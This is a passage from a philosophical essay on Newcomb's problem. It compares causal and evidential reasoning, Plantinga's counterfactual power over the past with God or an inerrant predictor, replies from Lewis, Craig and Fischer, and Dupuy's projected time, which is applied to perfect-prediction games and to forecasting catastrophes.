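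For the causal theory, let c be your probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth c × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth c × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Nothing you do now affects whether the million is there, so c is the same in both sums, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more however accurate the being is.

Nozick supported this way of reasoning with a medical case. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom had a fatal hereditary disease that also makes people studious. He slightly prefers graduate school to professional baseball. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the disease, but Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because whether the man has the disease is already settled.

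### What each side assumes

Plantinga thinks neither argument about the boxes is conclusive as it stands. The two-boxer seems to reason that if the million is there, it would still be there if you took both. But "A is true, so A would be true if P were" is not a valid form of argument. The fact that a vase is intact doesn't imply that it would be intact if someone had dropped it.

The two-boxer may instead start from the conditional that if the million were there and you took both, you would get $1,001,000. That is true, but it doesn't follow that if the million were there, then you would get $1,001,000 if you took both. Likewise, if someone had dropped a vase and it were intact, it would have survived a fall, but this is true even of a fragile vase.

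A two-boxer can fairly reply that dropping a vase affects it, whereas taking a box doesn't affect what somebody put in it eighty years ago. But this amounts to adding a premise that the rules of the game do not entail, that the contents would have been the same whatever you chose.

Plantinga thinks the one-boxer has "a better time of it", but she also has to assume something the rules do not supply, that if you were to take both boxes, the being would have known it. A long run of correct predictions makes this assumption probable at best, and Plantinga wonders how anyone could work out even the probability.

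### When God fills the boxes

Now suppose that the predictor is God, and that God would have been omniscient whichever choice you made. (Essential omniscience guarantees this, but Plantinga needs only the weaker assumption.) Suppose too that God would have kept to the rules of the game in either case. Then:

1. If you were to take both boxes, God would have believed that you would take both.
2. If you were to take both boxes and God had believed that you would, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.
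3. So if you were to take both boxes, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.

The inference is valid because line 2 repeats the supposition that you take both boxes. So you would get $1,000 by taking both boxes, and a parallel argument shows that you would get $1,000,000 by taking one. Plantinga therefore favors taking one box.

Suppose you will in fact take both boxes. Then the boxes contained only $1,000 eighty years ago, and this is as hard a fact as the ants' arrival. But if you are able to take only one box, you are able to do something such that, if you did it, the boxes would have contained $1,001,000 then.

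An Ockhamist can't justify taking one box merely by holding that God's prediction is a soft fact, because the payoff depends on what is in the box. Suppose she says that God's belief could have been different but that the empty box is fixed. Then if you took one box, God would have foreseen it and still left the box empty, contrary to the rules. She must either accept this or deny that you can take one box, and the denial concedes the case to the fatalist. Plantinga's argument for one-boxing therefore needs counterfactual power over hard facts, such as what is in the box. The softness of God's belief only removes one objection to line 1.

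### Michael

If the predictor could have been wrong, the distinction between hard and soft facts doesn't help the one-boxer, because the predictor's belief is presumably a hard fact, as is whether the money is in the box. The one-boxer then has to defend the backtracking counterfactual (if you took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it) without any support from the predictor's nature.

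Plantinga imagines such a predictor, called Michael. Michael knows what you will do and, as it happens, he would have known your choice whatever it was. He is mistaken in some possible worlds, but you have no power to make him mistaken. If Michael fills the boxes, lines 1 to 3 hold with his name in place of God's, and you should take one box. If you are going to take both, you have counterfactual power over Michael's belief as well as over the money.

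So one-boxing does not require essential omniscience. But Plantinga stipulates that line 1 is true of Michael, and it is harder to say what would make it true of anyone we might meet. In a footnote he suggests that he could know his wife or child so well that, if she were to do something else, he would have believed that she would do it. People do talk this way, but they also say that he would be astonished if she did something else, and his knowing her well doesn't settle which is right.

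Some one-boxers look to the chooser for the missing support. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue that a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, and compare this to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. Perhaps, then, a different choice would have been accompanied by different earlier intentions, which the predictor would have noticed. The essay *Can you control the past?* has a clearer example, in which two identical deterministic programs receive the same inputs, so their outputs could differ only if a machine broke down. Most predictors have much less complete information about the people they predict.

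Michael also raises a problem for Pike's same-past test. In some possible world with all our hard facts, including Michael's belief that you will take both boxes, you take one and he is wrong. If such a world were enough to show what you can do, you could make Michael wrong, and by hypothesis you can't. Mackie (2021), in *Ability, relevant possibilities, and the fixity of the past*, distinguishes the claim that whenever someone can do a thing, she does it in some world with the same past from the claim that *only* worlds with the same past bear on what she can do. One may grant the first and deny the second. Plantinga can say that you are able to take one box, and that you do so in some world with the same past, but that this world isn't the one that would have been actual if you had taken one box.

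### Two-boxing with a perfect predictor

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that it is rational to decide by asking what would happen if you performed each act. They would take both boxes even from an "infallible" predictor, meaning one who is in fact always right, knowing that they would get only $1,000. As *Two-boxing is irrational* explains, they can consistently say that if you are going to take both boxes, then had you taken only one, the predictor would have failed to foresee it and made his first mistake.

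That paper doubts that English speakers use such conditionals this way. If a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep got up at eight, we may truly say that he would have gone to bed at ten if he had got up at six. But the paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate what they mean, and the question is then why their kind of conditional should guide a choice.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that a choice should be based on what depends causally on it. He allows that some counterfactuals backtrack but is not persuaded by them. By his ordinary standard, which keeps the past as nearly unchanged as possible, taking one box would leave you $1,000 poorer than taking both. When one-boxers ask why he isn't rich, Lewis says that he never had the choice of a million, because the predictor reserved the millions for irrational people.

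He concedes, though, that one-boxers need not accept this, since they can deny that a predictor could openly reward what they consider irrational. Suppose the predictor instead announced that he would reward whichever choice the evidential theory calls irrational. Expecting a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational by the evidential theory, so he could not do what he announced.

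Terence Horgan thought that the Newcomb problem calls for a different standard. You are almost certain that the predictor was right, so when you ask what would happen if you took both boxes, you should consider worlds in which he is still right, even if their past differs slightly from the actual one. Critics called this circular, and Horgan later described the debate as a "hopeless stalemate". Craig thinks Horgan gave up too easily. Craig also likes John Ferejohn's table, whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Neither choice is better in both columns, so the two-boxer's argument no longer works. But if the predictor has already predicted that you will take both, you make him wrong by taking one. Your choice therefore helps decide which column you are in, which gives a two-boxer good reason to reject the table.

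Craig's argument is stronger when the predictor is God. Craig sees no need for backward causation, because your choice makes a proposition about the future true and God knows all true propositions. He adds that if God could not have been mistaken, even Lewis's standard favours taking one box, because you get only $1,000 in every possible world in which you take both. This last claim is too strong, because God might have foreseen that you would take both and filled the box anyway. A world in which God did so would match more of our past than one with an empty box. Craig needs to hold the rules fixed, as Plantinga explicitly does.

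Being able to see into the box would also matter. Craig says that if you saw the million and took both boxes, the million would have been a hallucination or somehow unreal. It seems simpler to say that God could not play this game with everyone. If someone would take both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing the box empty, any prediction God acted on would be wrong.

### Fischer and Carlson

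In a 1994 book, Fischer tried to break the stalemate by granting the one-boxer's backtracking counterfactuals but still recommending two boxes. *Newcomb's Problem* (Fischer 2001) restates the argument for an inerrant predictor, one who is never wrong but could have been. The argument is that you can do only what would extend the actual past, so only worlds with that past should count when you deliberate. The million is either there in all of those worlds or in none of them, and in both cases you do better by taking both boxes.

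Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, objected that these claims are inconsistent. Suppose you can take one box and can also take both, and that the backtracking counterfactuals are true. If you took one box, a world with the million in it would be actual. You can bring this about just by taking that box, so that world must be accessible to you. By the same reasoning, a world where the box is empty must also be accessible to you. But these worlds have different pasts, and Fischer allows you access to only one past.

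Fischer replies with the example of a man who, because of a childhood trauma, cannot bring himself to pick up a snake. If he picked one up, that would show that the trauma had never happened, but it doesn't follow that a world without the trauma is open to him. So what would be true if you did something may not show what is open to you.

The man with the snake can't do the thing in question, though, whereas the puzzle supposes that you can take either one box or both. Fischer also answers more generally that the world that would be actual if you took both need not be one of the worlds open to you. This is consistent, but it makes his advice puzzling. Suppose the million is there. He recommends taking both because there is an open world in which you do and get $1,001,000. Yet he grants that if you did take both, that world would not be actual and you would get $1,000. It is hard to see why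 someone who wants money should be guided by a world that would not come about.

Fischer recommends taking one box if the predictor could not have been wrong. Only one choice can then extend the actual past, and you don't know which, but you would be much better off if it were one-boxing. Jordan Howard Sobel found this strange, since someone who knows that one of two doors is sealed can only wonder which she will leave by. In a review of Sobel's book, Fischer (2001) replies that a person can make a choice without *having* a choice, and can still ask which door it would be better to choose. His one-boxer has no counterfactual power over the money and only one real option.

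The paper *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes a rule that seems to divide the cases in the same way. The rule values an option by what happens in worlds where you take it and everything your decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is, assuming such worlds exist. With a fallible predictor, you could take both boxes whether or not the million is there, so the rule favors two-boxing. With an essentially omniscient God who keeps to the rules of the game, and whose beliefs you do not cause, you could take both only if the opaque box were empty. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000.

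### News from the future

Recent writers have asked whether knowledge of the future is a special problem for causal decision theory. Gallow, who thinks it isn't, describes two gifts under a Christmas tree, one for you and one for your sister. One gift contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a sticker that doesn't affect who opens which gift, and a reliable oracle tells you that the gift you will put it on contains the toy. Putting the sticker on your own gift would be good news, but Gallow thinks it wouldn't help you get the toy.

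A one-boxer who follows Plantinga can agree with him. God fills the box according to his prediction, but Santa packed the toy without consulting the oracle, so nothing in Santa's case corresponds to line 2. Suppose your gift holds the toy. If you had put the sticker on your sister's gift instead, the oracle would presumably have said that the stickered gift held coal. So taking one box from God doesn't commit anyone to the evidential theory.

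In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) retell a grimmer case from Nikk Effingham. Effingham's future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports a nuclear war that kills everyone else. Nobody can change the past, but the report might be false. Effingham argues that you should trick his present self into believing in a war that never happened, poison him with polonium and send him back in time. A causal theorist will object that faking the evidence of a war does not prevent one.

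Effingham's answer relies on the idea that causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, likewise defends a modest subjectivism about causation. If they are right, taking one box from God might count as causing the million to be there, and causing the past would be much harder to distinguish from having counterfactual power over it. Bourne and Caddick Bourne see no need to go so far. They think a two-boxer can keep choosing both boxes even when she has news from the future, and that she may look absurd when she misses a fortune without being irrational.

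## Dupuy's projected time and games between perfect predictors

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who began as an economist, thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers can both be rational because they reason in two different kinds of time. He developed this view in papers from 1992 and 2000, and later helped turn it into a theory of games in which every player foresees what the others will do. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who has no stake in what you choose, the predictors in these games have payoffs of their own, so a player who dislikes what she foresees may act to stop it.

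### Occurring time and projected time

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy regards occurring time as our ordinary picture of time. In this picture, the past is fixed and the future has many branches, only one of which will become actual. Someone who thinks about Newcomb's boxes this way holds their contents fixed, compares the two branches ahead of her and takes both boxes.

Projected time is a loop in which the past causes the future, but people in the past also act on what they expect the future to be. Someone who reasons in projected time holds the future fixed and lets the past vary with it. To compare her options, she can treat each in turn as the fixed future and work out which past goes with it. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box goes with a past in which the predictor put the million in it, and taking both boxes goes with a past in which the predictor left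 it empty.

*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) states the 2000 paper's claims in terms of counterfactuals. In projected time, the past depends counterfactually on the present, but the future does not. Dupuy illustrates the fixed future with Oedipus, who would have killed his father and married his mother whatever anyone did to prevent it.

In projected time, the past depends on the present in a way much like the power that Plantinga gave Paul over the ants, and Dupuy also distinguishes this dependence from causing the past. But Dupuy's fixed future does not suit an Ockhamist. For Plantinga, if Paul were to mow, the future would be different as well as the past. Dupuy writes that in projected time any event that is not part of the present or the future is impossible. (The ancient philosopher Diodorus Cronus held a similar view, and Dupuy says he had to find a new answer to Diodorus's argument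 for it.) Taken literally, this makes Paul's mowing impossible, so Plantinga could no longer say Paul has the power to mow.

Dupuy still wants to keep free will. He argues that our being free doesn't imply that statements about our future actions are neither true nor false. Plantinga would agree. But even if it is true that Paul won't mow, it is still possible for him to mow, and Dupuy's fixed future doesn't seem to leave that possibility open.

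According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy requires a metaphysics to be consistent and useful for the problem at hand, but not to be true. He compares this standard to Henri Poincaré's view that one may choose a geometry for its convenience. Plantinga, by contrast, was arguing about what would really have happened to the ants. A two-boxer can grant that projected time is a convenient way to think and still ask whether the million would have been in the box.

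### The assurance game

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) apply projected time to games in which players take turns. Their simplest example is an exchange in which one side has to go first. Peter can stop or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate or defect.

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |
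| Peter trusts, Mary defects | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts from the last move. If Mary's turn comes, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so she will defect. Peter can work this out, and he prefers 0 to −1, so he stops. Both players get 0, although both would have preferred the exchange.

Fourny and colleagues instead ask what the players could do if everyone knew all along what they were going to do. They assume that the outcome and all the reasoning behind it are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. They then strike out the outcomes that could not survive being known, using two principles:

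- Preemption: strike out an outcome if the player whose turn it is, on foreseeing it, has another move that guarantees her more, whatever happens afterwards.
- Rational choice: if every remaining outcome of one move is better for that player than every remaining outcome of her other moves, she makes that move.

Both principles apply only at points that the game is known to reach, so the reasoning begins with Peter:

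1. Suppose both players know that Peter will trust Mary and that she will defect. Peter would lose 1, and he can guarantee himself 0 by stopping. So he would stop, and what they supposedly knew would be false. Preemption strikes this outcome out.
2. Stopping gives Peter 0, and trusting Mary can now lead only to 1. By rational choice, he trusts her.
3. The only outcome left for Mary is to cooperate, so both players get 1.

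The result is the game's Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. Peter's option of stopping rules out Mary's defection even though he never stops, which may seem odd. The authors reply that step 1 is a proof by contradiction. The supposition that everyone knows Mary will defect leads to a contradiction, so it is false, but it does not follow that Peter stops.

The order of the steps affects the outcome. If the players applied preemption to Mary's move first, they would strike out cooperation, because defecting guarantees her 2 instead of 1. Peter would then stop, as in backward induction. The authors begin with Peter because, at the outset, nobody has established that Mary's turn will come.

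The same method gives a more dramatic result in a longer game. A referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and on each turn a player either takes the pot, ending the game, or leaves it to grow. In the paper's version, the other player can get something too, and Peter's payoffs at the five possible endings are 1, 0, 3, 2 and 5. Under backward induction Peter takes the first dollar, but perfect predictors leave the pot until the end. Mary can't take it on her first turn, because Peter would have foreseen getting 0 and taken his dollar. She can't take it on her second turn either, because he would have foreseen getting 2 and taken 3 on the turn before. So Peter finishes with 5.

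This game also illustrates a well-known difficulty for backward induction. To conclude that Peter should take the first dollar, the players must ask what rational players would do on later turns, which rational players never reach. Fourny and colleagues cite Philip Reny's 1992 result that common knowledge of rationality is contradictory at every such turn in this game. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does lead to backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker denied it. Joseph Halpern traced their disagreement to two readings of the claim that a player would be rational if she reached a given turn.

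The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium avoids this difficulty because it requires rationality only at the points the players actually reach. But if somebody's mistake takes a player to a point that the theory excludes, she has no equilibrium strategy to follow.

### What the theorems cover

Dupuy conjectured in 2000 that a solution of this kind always exists, is unique and is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Fourny and colleagues proved all three claims for finite games with no chance moves (such as the roll of a die), in which players move in turn, know every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. They work with two players but say the method extends easily to any number.

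At least one outcome always survives. The player whose turn it is would strike out an outcome only for something better, so she never strikes out her favorite of those remaining.

Now suppose that outcomes survived under two different moves, and consider the surviving outcome she likes least. She prefers every outcome that survived under the other move, so she would have made that move if she had foreseen the worst outcome, and preemption should have eliminated that outcome. All the surviving outcomes must therefore follow a single move, which she makes. Repeating this argument at each turn leaves exactly one outcome.

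To show that the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, suppose some other outcome were better for both players. At some point, a player struck out that outcome because a move guaranteed her more. The equilibrium outcome was not struck out, so it gives her at least as much as that move guaranteed. The other outcome is therefore worse for her, which contradicts the supposition.

When players choose simultaneously, a solution may not exist. The existence proof depends on only one player moving at each stage, so that nobody else can strike out that player's favorite outcome at that stage. If two players choose at once, each may have reason to strike out the other's favorite.

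The equilibrium is Pareto optimal, but the authors note that it does not always improve on backward induction for both players. A small change to the assurance game gives an example. Suppose Mary gets 3 if Peter stops, and everything else stays the same. Under backward induction, Peter still stops, and Mary gets 3. Under perfect prediction, Peter still trusts her and she still cooperates, but she gets only 1.

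### Why should Mary cooperate?

A two-boxer will object that once Mary's turn comes, Peter has already trusted her, so nothing she does can affect his move, and defecting gives her 2 instead of 1. Fourny and colleagues reply that she should treat Peter's move as depending counterfactually on hers, because if she had been going to defect, he would have foreseen it and stopped. They compare her to a firm that allows for its rival's reaction when choosing its output, except that Peter has reacted in advance.

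On their view, both sides are rational but make different assumptions about counterfactuals. The two-boxer assumes that a correct prediction could have been wrong, and the one-boxer assumes that the predictor would also have been right about a different choice. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, reach a similar diagnosis using Bayes nets, which represent how the probabilities of events depend on one another. They find that the two recommendations assume different nets connecting the choice with the prediction.

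The economist David Kreps, commenting on Dupuy's work in 2009, saw no reason to reserve the word "rational" for one universal model of behaviour. He wrote that people behave differently in different situations, and that to privilege one model was "if not demonstrably silly, at least demonstrably misleading". Fourny and colleagues quote him in support. His remark does support the idea that there can be more than one theory of rational choice, but it gives Mary no particular reason to use theirs.

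The dispute is also probably not just about which counterfactuals are true. Fischer accepted the one-boxer's counterfactuals about an inerrant predictor but still recommended taking both boxes, because he disagreed about which possibilities should guide a choice.

Fourny and colleagues make the dependence look easier to establish than it is. They say that counterfactual dependence amounts to statistical dependence if one treats events and decisions as random variables. But in Nozick's medical case the disease depends statistically, and not counterfactually, on the man's choice, since choosing baseball would not have spared him the disease. Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, had already discussed cases in which a single cause produces both a choice and something bad, such as R. A. Fisher's smoking case. He described the evidential reasoner in these cases as crediting herself with a power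 over the past and observing herself as if from outside. He found the same two features in the sunk cost fallacy and weakness of will, which counts against reasoning this way.

Perfect foresight would supply a better connection than a statistical link, but if Mary's turn has come, she already knows that Peter has trusted her. Unlike the usual chooser in Newcomb's problem, she is like someone who can see the million in the box. This makes it hard to say what power she could have over the past. She can defect only if Peter has not stopped, so her defecting and his stopping could not both have happened, whereas Paul's mowing and the ants' staying away could have.

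It still makes sense to say that if Mary had been going to defect *if given the chance*, Peter would have foreseen this and stopped. But the condition describes what she would do in a situation that never arises, so the game does not give her counterfactual power over the past in Plantinga's sense, which requires an act that she is able to perform. Fourny and colleagues say that their theory leaves the players free, but they exclude Mary's defection because it can't happen among rational players who foresee everything. This is closer to Pike's conclusion about Jones than to Plantinga's about Paul.

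The problem is clearer in the altered assurance game, where Mary gets 3 if Peter stops. If she holds Peter's trust fixed, she should defect, because defecting would get her 2 and cooperating only 1. If she lets the past vary, she should still want to be someone who would defect, since Peter would then have stopped and she would have got 3. Yet in the equilibrium she cooperates and gets 1. Cooperating goes with a past that is worse for her, so she can't justify it by appeal to a better past. The only remaining argument for cooperating is the claim that, given the theory's assumptions, no rational player in her position defects.

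Another criticism could draw on *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999), which proposes a principle that would block paradoxical self-referring reasoning by rational agents, and applies it to Newcomb's problem. Players who begin by assuming they know the result of their own reasoning might well violate such a principle. Fourny and colleagues can answer that their procedure is not circular in a damaging way, since it tests a finite list of outcomes and always leaves one. This defends the calculation well, but Mary can follow every step and still wonder why she should not take the 2.

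The authors add that the players need only believe in perfect prediction to reach the equilibrium. This is true, but it weakens Mary's reason further. If Peter only believes that he can foresee her move, she could defect and get 2, and only her false belief prevents her. The authors also suggest that two-boxers could use the equilibrium as the basis for a contract. An enforceable contract would certainly help Peter and Mary in the original game, but it would do so by penalizing defection, which gives two-boxers a reason to cooperate.

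### Forecasting a catastrophe

Dupuy also uses projected time to think about disasters such as climate change. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* he argues that people fail to act less because they are uncertain than because they cannot believe what they know. He thinks occurring time makes this worse, because a disaster on one of many branches does not seem real. If people prevent the disaster, it remains an unrealized possibility, and their efforts look unnecessary afterwards.

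Dupuy compares a warning in occurring time to a traffic report that tells drivers which roads will be crowded so that they will avoid them. Such a warning is not strictly a prediction, because it describes what would happen if nobody acted on it, and it can succeed without coming true. In projected time, a forecaster has to find a fixed point, meaning a future that will still come about after people hear the forecast and react to it. Dupuy's example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, which aimed to produce a picture of the future attractive and credible enough that people would act to bring it about.

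A forecast of disaster works in the opposite way. If people believe it and act effectively, they prevent the disaster and make the forecast false. *Diabolical Diagramming* gives the example of the biblical prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would be overthrown. The people repented, and God spared them. A disaster that people fully avert therefore can't be a fixed point.

Dupuy solves this by giving the disaster a small probability, ε, of happening by accident. The future then contains both the disaster and its avoidance, so people take the threat seriously enough to avoid it with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the future would contain no disaster to deter anyone, and deterrence would fail completely. Dupuy denies that the accident and its absence are two branches, because projected time does not branch. He compares them to superposed states in quantum mechanics and calls the future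 partly indeterminate.

This proposal is separate from the theory of games and does not follow from it. Both require that a prediction still hold once it is known. But the theorems cover games without chance moves, which end in a single definite outcome, and they yield no probability or superposition. If anything, the assurance game counts against Dupuy's view that a catastrophe cannot deter unless it has some chance of happening. In equilibrium the probability that Peter stops is zero, yet the threat of his stopping still rules out Mary's defection.

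He could reply that the two cases pose different problems, because Peter and Mary are perfect reasoners who can be persuaded by a proof by contradiction, whereas actual people ignore disasters that do not seem real to them. That is plausible, but it makes the argument for ε depend on psychology. It is not obvious why people who ignore a considerable risk in a branching future would respond to a tiny one in a fixed future.

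Ordinary branching time can also explain why some remaining risk is useful. Bernard Brodie, a nuclear strategist quoted in Inference's *MAD Made World*, thought deterrence works partly because people fear it may fail. People can have this fear while seeing war as one of several possible futures.

*Diabolical Diagramming* also describes a version of Dupuy's proposal in which the catastrophe is not at the fixed point. The forecaster says that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by a chosen later date. If that date arrives without a catastrophe, the statement becomes false, but it was true when the forecaster made it. Letting the truth of statements about necessity change over time removes the contradiction, but it also removes much of the fear, because anyone who understands the arrangement knows that the forecast may turn out false when the date arrives.

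The article objects that Dupuy's method needs people to coordinate around a shared picture of the future, but some powerful people profit from fossil fuels and may expect to shelter themselves from the consequences. Others may lose heart when they realize this. The article also cites Benoît Pelopidas, who worries that people who see how hard the proposal is to carry out may just hope for good luck. Dupuy concedes that he isn't offering a plan for political action. The assurance game has a similar weakness, since Peter gains 1 by trusting Mary if she reasons as he does, but loses 1 if she is a two-boxer.
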